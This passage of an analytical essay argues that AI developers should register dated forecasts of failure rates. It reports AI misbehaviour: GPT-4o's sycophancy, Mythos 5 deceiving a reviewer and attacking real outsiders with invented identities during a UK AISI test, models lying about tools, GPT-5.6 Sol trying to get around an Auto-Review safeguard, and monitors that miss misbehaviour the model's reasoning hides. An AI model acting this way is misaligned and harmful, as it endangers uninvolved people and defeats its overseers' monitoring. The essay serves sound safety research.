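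Both sides in a dispute can exploit this. The probability of the exact accident is a product:

P(these machines) = P(unauthorised deletion) × P(these machines, given an unauthorised deletion)

A developer that says an accident surprised it can point to the second factor, which is tiny for every accident. The victim can point to the first factor, or to something broader still, and reply that everyone knew agents made mistakes. Both are true. Courts have long heard similar disputes over how generally to describe a harm, but they hear them after the harm, when each side knows which description helps its case.

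A sensible level of detail is the one at which a precaution works. Requiring the agent to check each machine's name against the user's instruction before deleting it would have prevented this accident. The same check would have worked equally well for machines 8, 9 and 10, so the machine numbers add nothing a careful developer could have used. "Causes damage" is too broad because no single precaution addresses it. Two failures should have separate entries when different precautions would prevent them.

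This test can't settle cases where nobody thinks of the precaution until after the accident, and it still lets the developer choose how broadly to define the failure. The developer could limit this freedom by registering nested forecasts, for instance 400 unauthorised deletions per million sessions, 40 with no surviving backup, and 5 in which the agent had also picked a substitute target. Readers could check the figures against each other, since a narrower event can't be more common than a broader one that contains it. The developer also couldn't switch to a more convenient description later, because it would have given a number for each.

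### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model flattering them and endorsing plainly bad ideas. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

Sycophancy was already a known type of failure. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and the version published that February had a section telling them not to be sycophantic. Sharma, Tong, Korbak and colleagues at Anthropic had also shown in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) that five leading AI assistants tended to tell users what they wanted to hear. They traced this partly to human raters, who sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one.

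*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, which OpenAI published on 2 May 2025, describes how the company tested a new version of its model before release. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, but none of the evaluations specifically tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway, and later called this the wrong decision. The company thought that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

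OpenAI had foreseen that a model might flatter its users, but there is no record that it had estimated how much this update would increase the flattery. For one entry, OpenAI could have been required to forecast the share of sampled conversations in which the model praises a user's plan but criticises the same plan when it is presented as a stranger's. To fill in the forecast, OpenAI would have needed a measurement, and would have noticed that it had none. This may be the best argument for the format, because the benefit comes before release and doesn't depend on anyone scoring the forecast. OpenAI could still have guessed a low figure and carried on, but the testers who were uneasy about the model would have had a specific number to dispute.

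Better definitions would not have been enough in this case if developers had to register forecasts only with each new model, as they now publish system cards with major releases. The April release was one of several updates to the personality and helpfulness of a model that had been on sale for almost a year, so nobody would have registered a forecast for it.

### The July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5

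In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, asked models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network as part of a cybersecurity exercise. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of those 10 runs to Mythos 5, which had 43 runs in total. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

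Anthropic had published its system card for the model about seven weeks earlier. It wrote that Mythos 5 "does sometimes still engage in reckless or destructive actions" in pursuit of a user's goals, and that studies of the model's internal workings indicated that it was aware of transgressing. Anthropic also gave examples of the model's shortcomings, including one in which the model tried to pass off its own code as a human's to avoid a second review. In its launch announcement, Anthropic described the model's overall level of misaligned behaviour as low and similar to that of an earlier model, Opus 4.8.

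Whether Anthropic foresaw the incident depends on how the incident is described. Anthropic had said publicly that the model would sometimes act recklessly to finish a task, and had recorded a small deception meant to get code past a reviewer, which is recognisably the same kind of conduct. But it had not predicted that the model would deceive and attack strangers who had nothing to do with its task. Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) quotes Anthropic as calling the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", which is much stronger than anything in the June summary.

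UK AISI was more explicit about what it had failed to foresee. The conduct was more severe than it had anticipated, and it had not expected agents with internet access to use that access against real people. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to revisit that judgement. A dated forecast that expired with each new model would have required the institute to do so. This suggests that testers should register forecasts too, particularly when they themselves create the conditions for the failure.

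Those conditions would have decided whether an entry applied. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse in cyberattacks. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe wrongly that it could not succeed within the intended limits. If Anthropic's forecast had covered only models with the safeguards used for general availability, it would have excluded all nine runs, and Anthropic could have reported a perfect score. But UK AISI says such settings were common in tests of frontier models, so Anthropic could have registered a separate entry for them.

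Such an entry would also have had to specify what to count. UK AISI catalogued 19 actions in 10 runs but warned that they were not separate incidents, since most came from one sustained effort by one agent. The total could therefore be 19 failures, 10, or only a few. Counting runs gives Mythos 5 a failure rate of 9 in 43, or 21%. Even this rate needs care, because the runs did not all start from the same position. Later agents found and used accounts and instructions that an earlier agent had left in public.

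The October investigation, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), bears on the resolution rule because it found a gap between what models say and what they do. The researchers replayed the worst case in a simulation, editing Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. With about four edits, the model more often than not said, when asked directly, that an attack was harmful and out of bounds. With 16 edits, it still attacked in every sample. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Five of the six other models they tested showed a similar gap, though for some it depended on the exact question. A developer that based its forecast on what a model says it would do could therefore make the forecast far too low.

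Reading a model's reasoning is also a risky way to decide whether a failure occurred. OpenAI used this method to identify misaligned behaviour in GPT-5.6, and Mowshowitz objected that it catches only cases where the reasoning looks guilty. In the replays where a model attacked, Järviniemi and colleagues found explicit reasoning about real-world harm in only 11% to 57% of cases, depending on the model. Mythos 5 often concluded on poor grounds that its targets were simulated. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite Anthropic's analysis of one of its own earlier incidents, in which its after-the-fact monitor would probably not have flagged what Mythos 5 did because the model's mistaken reasoning would have appeared to justify it. The invented entry for the coding agent avoids this problem because it is judged by what happened to the files.

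The same researchers have since built 100 simulated scenarios that test whether a model will attack outsiders during a cybersecurity task, and have run eight models through them. It would now be hard for a developer to say that nobody has defined this failure, though that was a fair claim before July.

### The failure nobody listed

Any register will be incomplete. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) discuss an assumption behind most safety testing, that developers have thought of every relevant way a model could cause harm. They think a developer might, with enough expert help, defend the assumption for deliberate misuse, because the developer only has to find the routes that criminals would find. The assumption is much harder to defend for systems that act on their own, which may notice routes that no human has considered. Barnett and Thiergart want developers to state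 the assumption openly and justify it to outside experts. Anthropic states a version of it in its August risk report, as the numbered claim "Threat modeling is sufficient".

A register could put a number on this claim with a residual entry, a forecast for "none of the above". It might read, "There is a 5% chance that, within 90 days of release, the model will contribute to a death or to a loss of over $1 million in a way that no other entry covers." The adjudicator would decide whether each serious incident fitted any other entry. Some lesser failures are certain to fit no entry, so for these the developer could forecast the share of confirmed incidents that will fall outside the list.

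One residual forecast reveals little, but a series can show whether a developer overestimates its ability to anticipate failures. If it forecasts a 5% chance of a serious surprise for each of ten releases and four of them produce one, it was almost certainly overconfident, because the chance of four or more would be about 1 in 1,000 if the forecasts were right and the releases independent. Somebody also has to look for surprises, as OpenAI did by auditing for new types of failure alongside its 2026 forecasts.

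A residual forecast, such as a 30% chance of "something else", can't show that a developer foresaw any particular harm. The developer has been honest about its ignorance, but it hasn't identified anything it could have prevented.

This leads to the serious objection that a register could help a developer plead surprise after a failure. At present, the developer has only its word and whatever turns up in its emails to support that claim. With a register, it could produce an official, dated list of forty failures that does not include the one that occurred. A shorter list would let it use this defence more often, so a developer might prefer to leave awkward failures out.

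The reply is weaker than it sounds, because an omission shows only that the developer didn't write the failure down, and a reasonable developer might have done so. If OpenAI had kept a register in April 2025 that omitted sycophancy, the best evidence against the company would have been its own Model Spec, which already described sycophancy. But a plaintiff can make that argument only about failures that someone had already described, and the list may still impress a jury.

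It would be better to let regulators, testers and rival companies also nominate failures for the list, and to require the developer to forecast a rate for each. After GPT-5.6, for example, every company selling a coding agent would have to forecast how often its agent deletes a substitute target. Nominations could pile up until the list resembles the risk section of a share prospectus. The cost of checking limits this somewhat, because each entry needs a rate and an auditor, and somebody has to decide which nominations are worth paying for.

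### What happened when medicine registered its trials

Medicine has tried registration on a large scale. A clinical trial measures many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure, and some may favour the treatment by chance. Researchers who pick their main outcome afterwards can therefore nearly always find a success.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, when researchers had to register the main outcome in advance, 2 (8%) did. Nearly half of the later trials found a benefit on some other cardiovascular measure, so many of them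 might have counted as successes without the registration requirement.

This suggests that registration removes a good deal of the selection of flattering results, but the evidence comes from comparing two periods, not from an experiment. Ordinary care for heart disease had improved by 2000, which makes it harder for a new drug to show an added benefit, and the easiest discoveries may already have been made. Kaplan and Irvin checked two other explanations and found that the share of trials using a placebo had not changed and that industry sponsorship made no difference to the chance of a positive result. With only 55 trials in one field, the exact size of registration's effect remains uncertain.

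*COMPare* (2019), by Ben Goldacre, Henry Drysdale and colleagues, tested whether researchers keep to what they register. The team checked every trial that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015. They compared the outcomes in each article with those in the trial's registry entry, or in its pre-trial protocol if that was public. Of the 67 trials, 58 (87%) had discrepancies serious enough for the team to write a letter of correction. On average, the articles correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added about five new outcomes per trial without saying so.

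All five journals had endorsed guidelines under which authors should declare such changes. The journals published 23 of the 58 letters, after a median delay of 99 days, but none of the 23 appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* or *JAMA*.

Goldacre's team could not have found the discrepancies without the registers. But the original entries were already public, and journal editors and reviewers had not reliably compared them with the articles. An AI developer could similarly switch outcomes by registering a rate per session and later reporting a rate per message, which would almost always be lower. The body that holds the register should therefore compare the entry with the reported result and publish the comparison on a date fixed in the entry, so that corrections don't depend on volunteers or on the goodwill of whoever published the mistake.

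## OpenAI's registered forecast of misbehaviour rates for GPT-5.4

In March 2026, OpenAI registered forecasts of how often GPT-5.4 Thinking would misbehave in each of 20 ways, and it later measured the actual rates with the same procedure. It published the results in June in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues. Most of the forecasts were fairly close, but they failed the main test OpenAI had set, which was to be more accurate than simply assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave exactly as often as its predecessor, GPT-5.2.

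### How deployment simulation works

Deployment simulation starts with real conversations between users and the current model. OpenAI picks user messages at random and cuts each conversation off after the chosen message. The new model then writes the next reply. If the sample resembles what users will ask after release, the share of bad replies in the simulation is a forecast of the share in real use.

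Before counting anything, OpenAI runs an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour not yet on its list. It adds any that matter, then finalises a grader for each category. A grader is a set of written instructions that another model, in this case GPT-5 Thinking, uses to decide whether a reply belongs in that category. OpenAI records the resulting rates. After release, it runs the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compares the two sets of rates.

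Freezing the graders prevents anyone from changing how a forecast is resolved after it is made. It also means that OpenAI is forecasting how often its graders will flag the model, which may differ from how often the model fails. If a grader misses half of all harassment both before and after release, those misses won't lower the forecast's measured accuracy.

Eleven of the 20 categories cover content that OpenAI restricts, such as harassment or unsafe help with self-harm. Most of the other nine are kinds of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool. OpenAI measured the actual rates in about 700,000 ChatGPT conversations from 12 to 26 March. It left out temporary chats, conversations with attached files, Enterprise customers and users who don't let the company use their chats to improve its models, so the rates describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic.

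Another advantage of real conversations is that models rarely classify them as tests. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to sort transcripts into tests and real use, it labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. It gave that label to at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each group of conventional tests, largely because of obvious cues such as exam-style questions. A developer that relied on conventional tests might therefore be forecasting how its model behaves in conversations it identifies as tests.

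The simulation replaces only one reply, so it can't show how a new model and a user would influence each other over a long conversation. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement. But they measured average rates, and a failure that builds up slowly with a few users would barely affect an average.

### Three versions of the forecast

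OpenAI registered the forecasts on the Open Science Framework (OSF), a public website where researchers lodge dated plans for their studies. It also registered three hypotheses:

- H1, the main one, was that its forecasts would be more accurate than simply assuming GPT-5.2's rates.
- H2 was that they would be more accurate than estimates from "Challenging Prompts", a set of real conversations that OpenAI had selected because earlier models handled them badly. This comparison covers only nine categories.
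- H3 was that no new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in 0.003% or more of ChatGPT's traffic.

OpenAI filed its first forecasts on 6 March. After GPT-5.4's release, it made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, leaving the categories, hypotheses, measurement window and scoring rule unchanged. By its own account, nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until 21 April. The team then found two errors in the figures for the rival methods and corrected both.

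For H1 and H2, the registered score for a category that the graders flag K times in N replies, when the forecast rate is p, is

score = −[K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)] / N

This is the logarithmic score averaged over all the replies. The differences in the table are in millionths, and a negative difference favours OpenAI's forecasts.

| Forecasts | H1: categories won | H1: mean difference | H1: p-value | H2: categories won | H2: mean difference | H2: p-value |
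|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 11 of 20 | +48 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | −58 | 0.13 |
| 20 April | 12 of 20 | −78 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | −92 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 11 of 20 | +32 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | −61 | 0.047 |

The p-value is the chance of a result at least this favourable to OpenAI if neither method were better. The test calculates it by reversing the signs of the category differences in every possible combination, of which there are 512 for nine categories. In April, only three of these, counting the actual result, were at least as favourable as the actual result, so the p-value was 3/512, or about 0.006.

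H1 therefore failed with all three versions. H2 did well in April, but Williams and colleagues say readers should not treat the final 0.047 as confirmation, because the team made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

One of those corrections shows how sensitive such a score can be to a single error. The registration gave GPT-5.2's rate of "fabricated facts" (claims that the model presents as true although its own reasoning indicates otherwise) as 74 per 100,000 replies, but this was a copying error and the real figure was 267.7. Correcting it improves the rival forecast's average score by about 110 millionths, which accounts for the entire change in H1 between April and the final analysis. OpenAI published both corrections even though they made its method look worse.

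H3 depended on a calculation of what the audit could miss. OpenAI assumed that the audit would find any new failure that appeared at least ten times in the sample. A failure with a true rate of 0.00286%, or 1 in 35,000, would appear about 20 times on average, with only a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. If there were ten such failures, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. The audit found nothing new, which is consistent with H3. However, the assumption that it finds every failure that appears at least ten times rests on one retrospective success, with a common behaviour called calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something.

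Williams and colleagues say that they filed the March forecasts before release, but Nolan's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work* (2026) reports that subscribers began receiving the model on 5 March, the day before the registration. The measurement window also points to 5 March, since it was to open seven days after release and opened on 12 March. Registering a day late could not have affected the test, because no outcomes from before 12 March counted. The delay would matter more to someone trying to establish what OpenAI expected when it decided to release the model.

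OpenAI did publish some estimates on the day of release, in its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026). It estimated that 99.9534% of replies would comply with its harassment policy, which leaves 46.6 violations per 100,000, and later observed 63.4. The card has similar figures for all eleven content categories. Ten of the estimated violation rates were too low, and the median error was a factor of 1.9. The April forecasts for the same categories had a median error of about 1.6, although their harassment forecast, 36.5, was further off than the card's. This comparison is rough because OpenAI's measurements changed in the meantime. For instance, GPT-5.2's rate of prohibited sexual content is 59.5 per 100,000 in the card and 88.7 in the June paper.

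The OSF record shows when OpenAI filed each forecast, but not when its staff first looked at the data. By 20 April, GPT-5.4 had been in use for more than six weeks, and all the evidence was on OpenAI's servers. There is no sign that anyone looked early, and the published results don't seem like those of a team trying to make itself look good. But outsiders have to trust the company on this point, as they did with its GPT-4 predictions in 2023.

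### How close the forecasts came

The table shows nine of the 20 categories, with rates per 100,000 replies.

| Category | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, April forecast | GPT-5.4, observed | Forecast wrong by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0 |
| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 | 1.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 | 1.7 |
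| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 |
| Self-harm | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 | 1.5 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.5 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the post announcing the research, reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 for several GPT-5 releases combined. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, an error of that size would mean a forecast of 15 or 6.7. The median error for the GPT-5.4 forecasts alone was about the same, and 15 of the 20 were within a factor of two.

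The other five forecasts were all too low. This could be chance, but most of the release-day figures were too low as well, and underestimating harm is more worrying than overestimating it. For example, OpenAI forecast a slight fall in emotional reliance, where the model encourages an unhealthy dependence on itself, but the rate more than doubled.

The forecast for lying about tools was the most impressive. The rate roughly tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the new level almost exactly. But this is the April figure, so it doesn't show that OpenAI expected the increase when it released the model.

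OpenAI's best-known result concerns the direction of change. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulations correctly predicted a rise or fall in 92% of cases (12 of 13), against 54% (7 of 13) for Challenging Prompts. There were only 13 such cases across three releases, and nine of them are from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, for which OpenAI produced its forecasts after the fact. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where the prompts had produced no failures from any model and so predicted no change. With smaller changes included, the simulations were right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

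Restricting the comparison to large changes also favours the simulation, because the assumption of no change is bound to do poorly when a rate moves a lot. For GPT-5.4, the simulation had the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories with large changes, but in only 3 of the other 9. Nobody knows on release day which categories will change that much. OpenAI's announcement reports the success with large changes but omits the failure of H1, the main registered hypothesis. It also calls the GPT-5.4 forecasts pre-registered without mentioning that the company revised them after release. The paper discloses both, and anyone can check it against the registration, but most people will read only the announcement.

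The worst miss was calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues accept that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the method. To find the cause, they ran GPT-5.4 again on conversations that users had really had with GPT-5.4, which splits the error into two parts:

forecast / observed = (simulated on GPT-5.2's conversations / simulated on GPT-5.4's conversations) × (simulated on GPT-5.4's conversations / observed)

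The first ratio differs from 1 if users talked to the two models about different things. The second differs from 1 if the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model is actually used. Most of the largest errors came from the second ratio. If the simulation had been perfectly realistic, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software that generated the simulated replies differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed this.

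This is encouraging, since a company can improve its software more easily than it can predict its users. But the two parts can cancel each other out, so an accurate forecast doesn't prove that the simulation is good. These results also come from successive versions of the same product. Williams and colleagues warn that the results are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do, which is when a forecast would be most useful.

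### Could an outsider do it?

OpenAI chose the categories, wrote the graders, ran them and counted the results. An auditor can't repeat the work because the conversations are private. Williams and colleagues therefore tested a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users agreed to share in return for free access to ChatGPT. They had each of three models write the last reply in 100,000 of them. The resulting forecasts of misbehaviour rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. When they used WildChat to judge which of two models would misbehave more in a given category, they were right 64% of the time.

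Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, which several graders use to detect dishonesty. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, but the increase was not statistically significant.

WildChat is much weaker at predicting misbehaviour by agents. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) reports that errors were about 37 times larger in the six categories most closely tied to agents' work than in the rest. This is unsurprising, since about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting. The coding agent that deleted the wrong virtual machines was doing a kind of work that barely appears in WildChat.

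Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies, with GPT-5.4 as the judge. Eleven of the models had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may judge OpenAI's models leniently. Using a different judge hardly changed the ranking, but that judge was also an OpenAI model.

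An auditor with early access to a model could use this method to register its own forecasts beside the developer's. Given the size of the errors, a twofold disagreement would mean little, but a tenfold one would justify questioning the developer closely. The auditor would still need the developer's logs to find out whose forecast was right. Sheahan and Carroll could measure WildChat's accuracy only because they work at OpenAI.

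### What the rates leave out

Self-harm is the category closest to the Raine case. OpenAI forecast 5.5 unsafe replies per 100,000 and observed 3.7, so it overestimated the rate. But the rate is a share of all replies, most of which have nothing to do with suicide. If one reply in 1,000 goes to a user at risk, 3.7 unsafe replies per 100,000 would mean that 3.7% of replies to at-risk users are unsafe. If the figure is one in 10,000, the share rises to 37%. OpenAI would need to publish a second forecast, covering only conversations with at-risk users, to record what it expected to happen to someone in Adam Raine's position.

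The registered score also gives little weight to rare harms. OpenAI's forecast was off by a factor of 3.5 for extremism and only 2.5 for fabricated facts, yet the second error counted about 40 times as much against it, because fabricated facts are much more common. This scoring is a reasonable way to test whether a forecasting method works, but it would be a poor measure of whether a developer understood its most serious risks. A regulator would probably want to score the severe categories separately.

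OpenAI estimates that the method does not work for failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, though at ChatGPT's scale many such failures would still reach people every week. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for it, but they did not do this for GPT-5.4. They recommend adversarial testing for catastrophic failures instead, so this forecast covers none of the harms that California's SB 53 was written to address.

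### The forecasts for later models

OpenAI has continued to publish estimates but has had trouble checking them. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (23 April 2026) estimated that about 0.056% of the model's replies (56 per 100,000) would violate OpenAI's harassment policy. It called the method "still experimental" and warned that some estimates had significant biases.

Nobody has learned how accurate those forecasts were. OpenAI said in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) that it had changed the simulation too much to compare them fairly with GPT-5.5's real rates, and promised to prioritise such comparisons in future. The new card forecasts 8.6 harassment violations per 100,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, down from 56. Most of that drop must come from the new method, because OpenAI also used it to simulate GPT-5.5 and found no significant difference in harassment between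 the two models.

OpenAI had a good reason to change its method, which was to improve it, and was open about the consequences. But it could have kept the old simulation and graders and run them once more on GPT-5.5's conversations. It would have had to do this if it had been obliged to report the result. It had no such obligation and faced no penalty, so by July it had checked its forecasts for only one of the three models for which it had published them.

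In the July card, OpenAI improved its method by simulating the old and new models side by side and forecasting the change between them, so that errors common to both simulations cancel out. For GPT-5.4, multiplying GPT-5.2's real harassment rate by the simulated change would have given a forecast of 54 instead of 36.5, much closer to the observed 63.4, though the forecast for sexual content would have been slightly worse. OpenAI also reported that the new method reproduced GPT-5.5's known rates with a median error of a factor of 1.2 for prohibited content and 1.5 for misalignment. Mowshowitz welcomed the greater attention to real traffic because he worries more about how often hateful output occurs in practice than about whether a determined user can extract it.

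OpenAI now also simulates coding agents, using its own employees' work. It can't let an unreleased model act on live systems, so a second model, given the original transcript and a copy of the code, imitates the responses of the agent's tools. OpenAI predicted that, compared with GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol would take more actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to. It saw a similar increase when it monitored the model's real use inside the company. This is the closest the July card comes to reporting a forecast with its outcome, although OpenAI cautions that its employees' work differs from its customers'.

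In August, OpenAI released updated models in ChatGPT, including a new default for free users. Their system card reports test scores on difficult prompts but has no section forecasting misbehaviour rates. This repeats the gap that the GPT-4o update exposed in 2025, since many more people use the default model than the one whose misbehaviour OpenAI had forecast a month earlier.

For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*, the model drew about half as many high-severity flags as GPT-5.6 Sol. It never tried to get around a safeguard called Auto-Review, which Sol tried to do 5% of the time. But OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than Sol. If the graders still depend on reading the model's reasoning, flags may have fallen partly because the graders miss more misbehaviour, and running the same graders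 after release would not reveal this.

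## Estimating and scoring failures too rare to appear in tests

OpenAI estimates that deployment simulation stops working for failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Many of the failures that matter most to courts and legislators are much rarer than that, and some may happen once or never. A developer can still estimate how likely they are by extrapolating from milder cases or asking experts, but the estimate may easily be wrong by a factor of ten. It is also hard to check, because usually nothing happens, and careful and complacent forecasters would both have predicted that.

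### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a developer runs n independent test conversations and none of them fails. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The highest rate still plausible, by the usual 95% standard, is the one at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step works because ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when p is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After a million clean conversations, the true rate could still be 3 per million, which would mean 3,000 failures in a billion conversations. The developer would need 30 million clean conversations to lower the limit to one in ten million. Williams and colleagues concede that a catastrophic failure with a true rate of one in ten million is unlikely to appear in a simulation of a million conversations.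 Its chance of appearing is about 10%.

A developer that registers this limit, "at most 3 per million", has reported the highest failure rate its test couldn't rule out, which may be far from the rate it expects. To get an expected rate from a count of zero, it has to add an assumption. OpenAI's convention is to add half a failure to the count and one reply to the total, so a million replies without a failure would give a forecast of about one failure in two million. Another standard convention adds a whole failure, which doubles the forecast to about one in a million. Because the same test result can support either forecast, a register entry should name the convention used.

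The rule of three also requires that the test conversations resemble real ones and that the grader catch every failure. If the grader misses half of them, the upper limit on the failure rate doubles.

### Extrapolating from the worst cases

A test conversation that ends well still contains some information about failure, because the model might have answered the same message differently on another try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, measure this with a query's "elicitation probability", the chance that a reply to it will show the unwanted behaviour. For most queries the figure is tiny. But the worst query in a large batch is worse than the worst in a small one, and the increase turns out to be fairly regular. If p(n) is the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds, then for large n

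−ln p(n) ≈ c · n^(−k)

where c and k are constants that Jones and colleagues estimate from the ten worst queries in the test.

Suppose, with invented figures, that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6 and one in 1,000 has at least 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4, and should shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries. One query in 10,000 should then reach about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, and one in 100,000 about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%. A developer that had tested 1,000 queries without seeing a failure could therefore predict that one query among 100,000 would produce the failure about once in 60 tries.

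To test the method, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Using several Anthropic models, they took 100 to 1,000 of these queries and forecast how bad the worst would be among as many as 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, but the average error was a factor of about 50, so some errors must have been very large. Underestimating is the worse error for a safety forecast, and the method did so in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the queries.

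Those figures are for the probability of one fixed sentence of instructions, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out every other way of giving the same help. A smaller test counted any reply containing a telltale keyword, and the average error was only a factor of about 1.5. This result is much more encouraging, but the probabilities had to be large enough to measure by sampling each query a few hundred times, which probably made them easier to forecast.

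These experiments extrapolated by at most a factor of about a thousand, while going from 1,000 test queries to a billion real ones requires a factor of a million. Jones and colleagues expect the method to work for larger deployments but have not tested this. They also assumed that real queries come from the same population as the test queries, which may not hold for misuse because people trying to misuse a model change their approach when one fails.

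The method also needs good estimates of small probabilities, and brute force is an expensive way to get them. A failure with a chance of 1 in 10,000 will appear about once in 10,000 replies. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost by making an unsafe copy of the model. They alter its internal activity so that it produces harmful replies often, then work out how much less likely the original model was to produce each one:

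estimated probability = average of [(original model's probability of the reply / unsafe copy's probability of it) × (1 if the reply is harmful, 0 if not)]

If half of the copy's replies are harmful, and the original is 5,000 times less likely than the copy to write each of those, the original's estimated rate of harmful replies is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Statisticians call this method importance sampling.

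Angell and colleagues tested the method on five small open models with 313 harmful requests. Single answers were misleading because one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked each one once, but to 74% at least once when asked each one 10,000 times. The new estimates generally matched brute-force estimates while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of about 1 in 10,000.

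That comparison could not check estimates for the rarest failures, because 10,000 brute-force samples give little information about anything much rarer than 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues also left out the requests for which brute force found no failures. They put one model's chance of answering a particular request harmfully at 5 in a trillion, and nobody has checked a figure that small. The estimates also depend on how a request is worded. When another AI model rephrased a question about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19%. A developer that bases a forecast on one wording of a dangerous question may therefore be wrong by several orders of magnitude about another wording.

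Importance sampling of this kind requires access to the model's weights, which outside auditors of commercial models rarely have. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) offers an alternative that needs only prompts and replies. The method divides a rare event into a series of more common ones, each more severe than the last. If 10% of prompts produce a long reply, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 10% of those produce an extremely long one, the chance of an extremely long reply is 1 in 1,000. Each stage starts from the worst prompts of the stage before, so the auditor doesn't have to wait for the rare event to turn up in an ordinary sample.

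Eshra and colleagues applied the method to GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 and needed as few as 200 queries for an estimate. But a program built their prompts from random numbers, and they warn that the results are not rates in real use. The method also needs a graded measure of severity, and it would be much harder to grade how close a reply comes to helping someone build a weapon than to grade its length.

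### Asking experts

Sampling a model's replies can't show what people will do with them. A forecast that a model will contribute to deaths has to account for how many people will try to misuse it, how skilled they are, and the chance that somebody stops them. Developers have to rely largely on judgement to estimate these factors.

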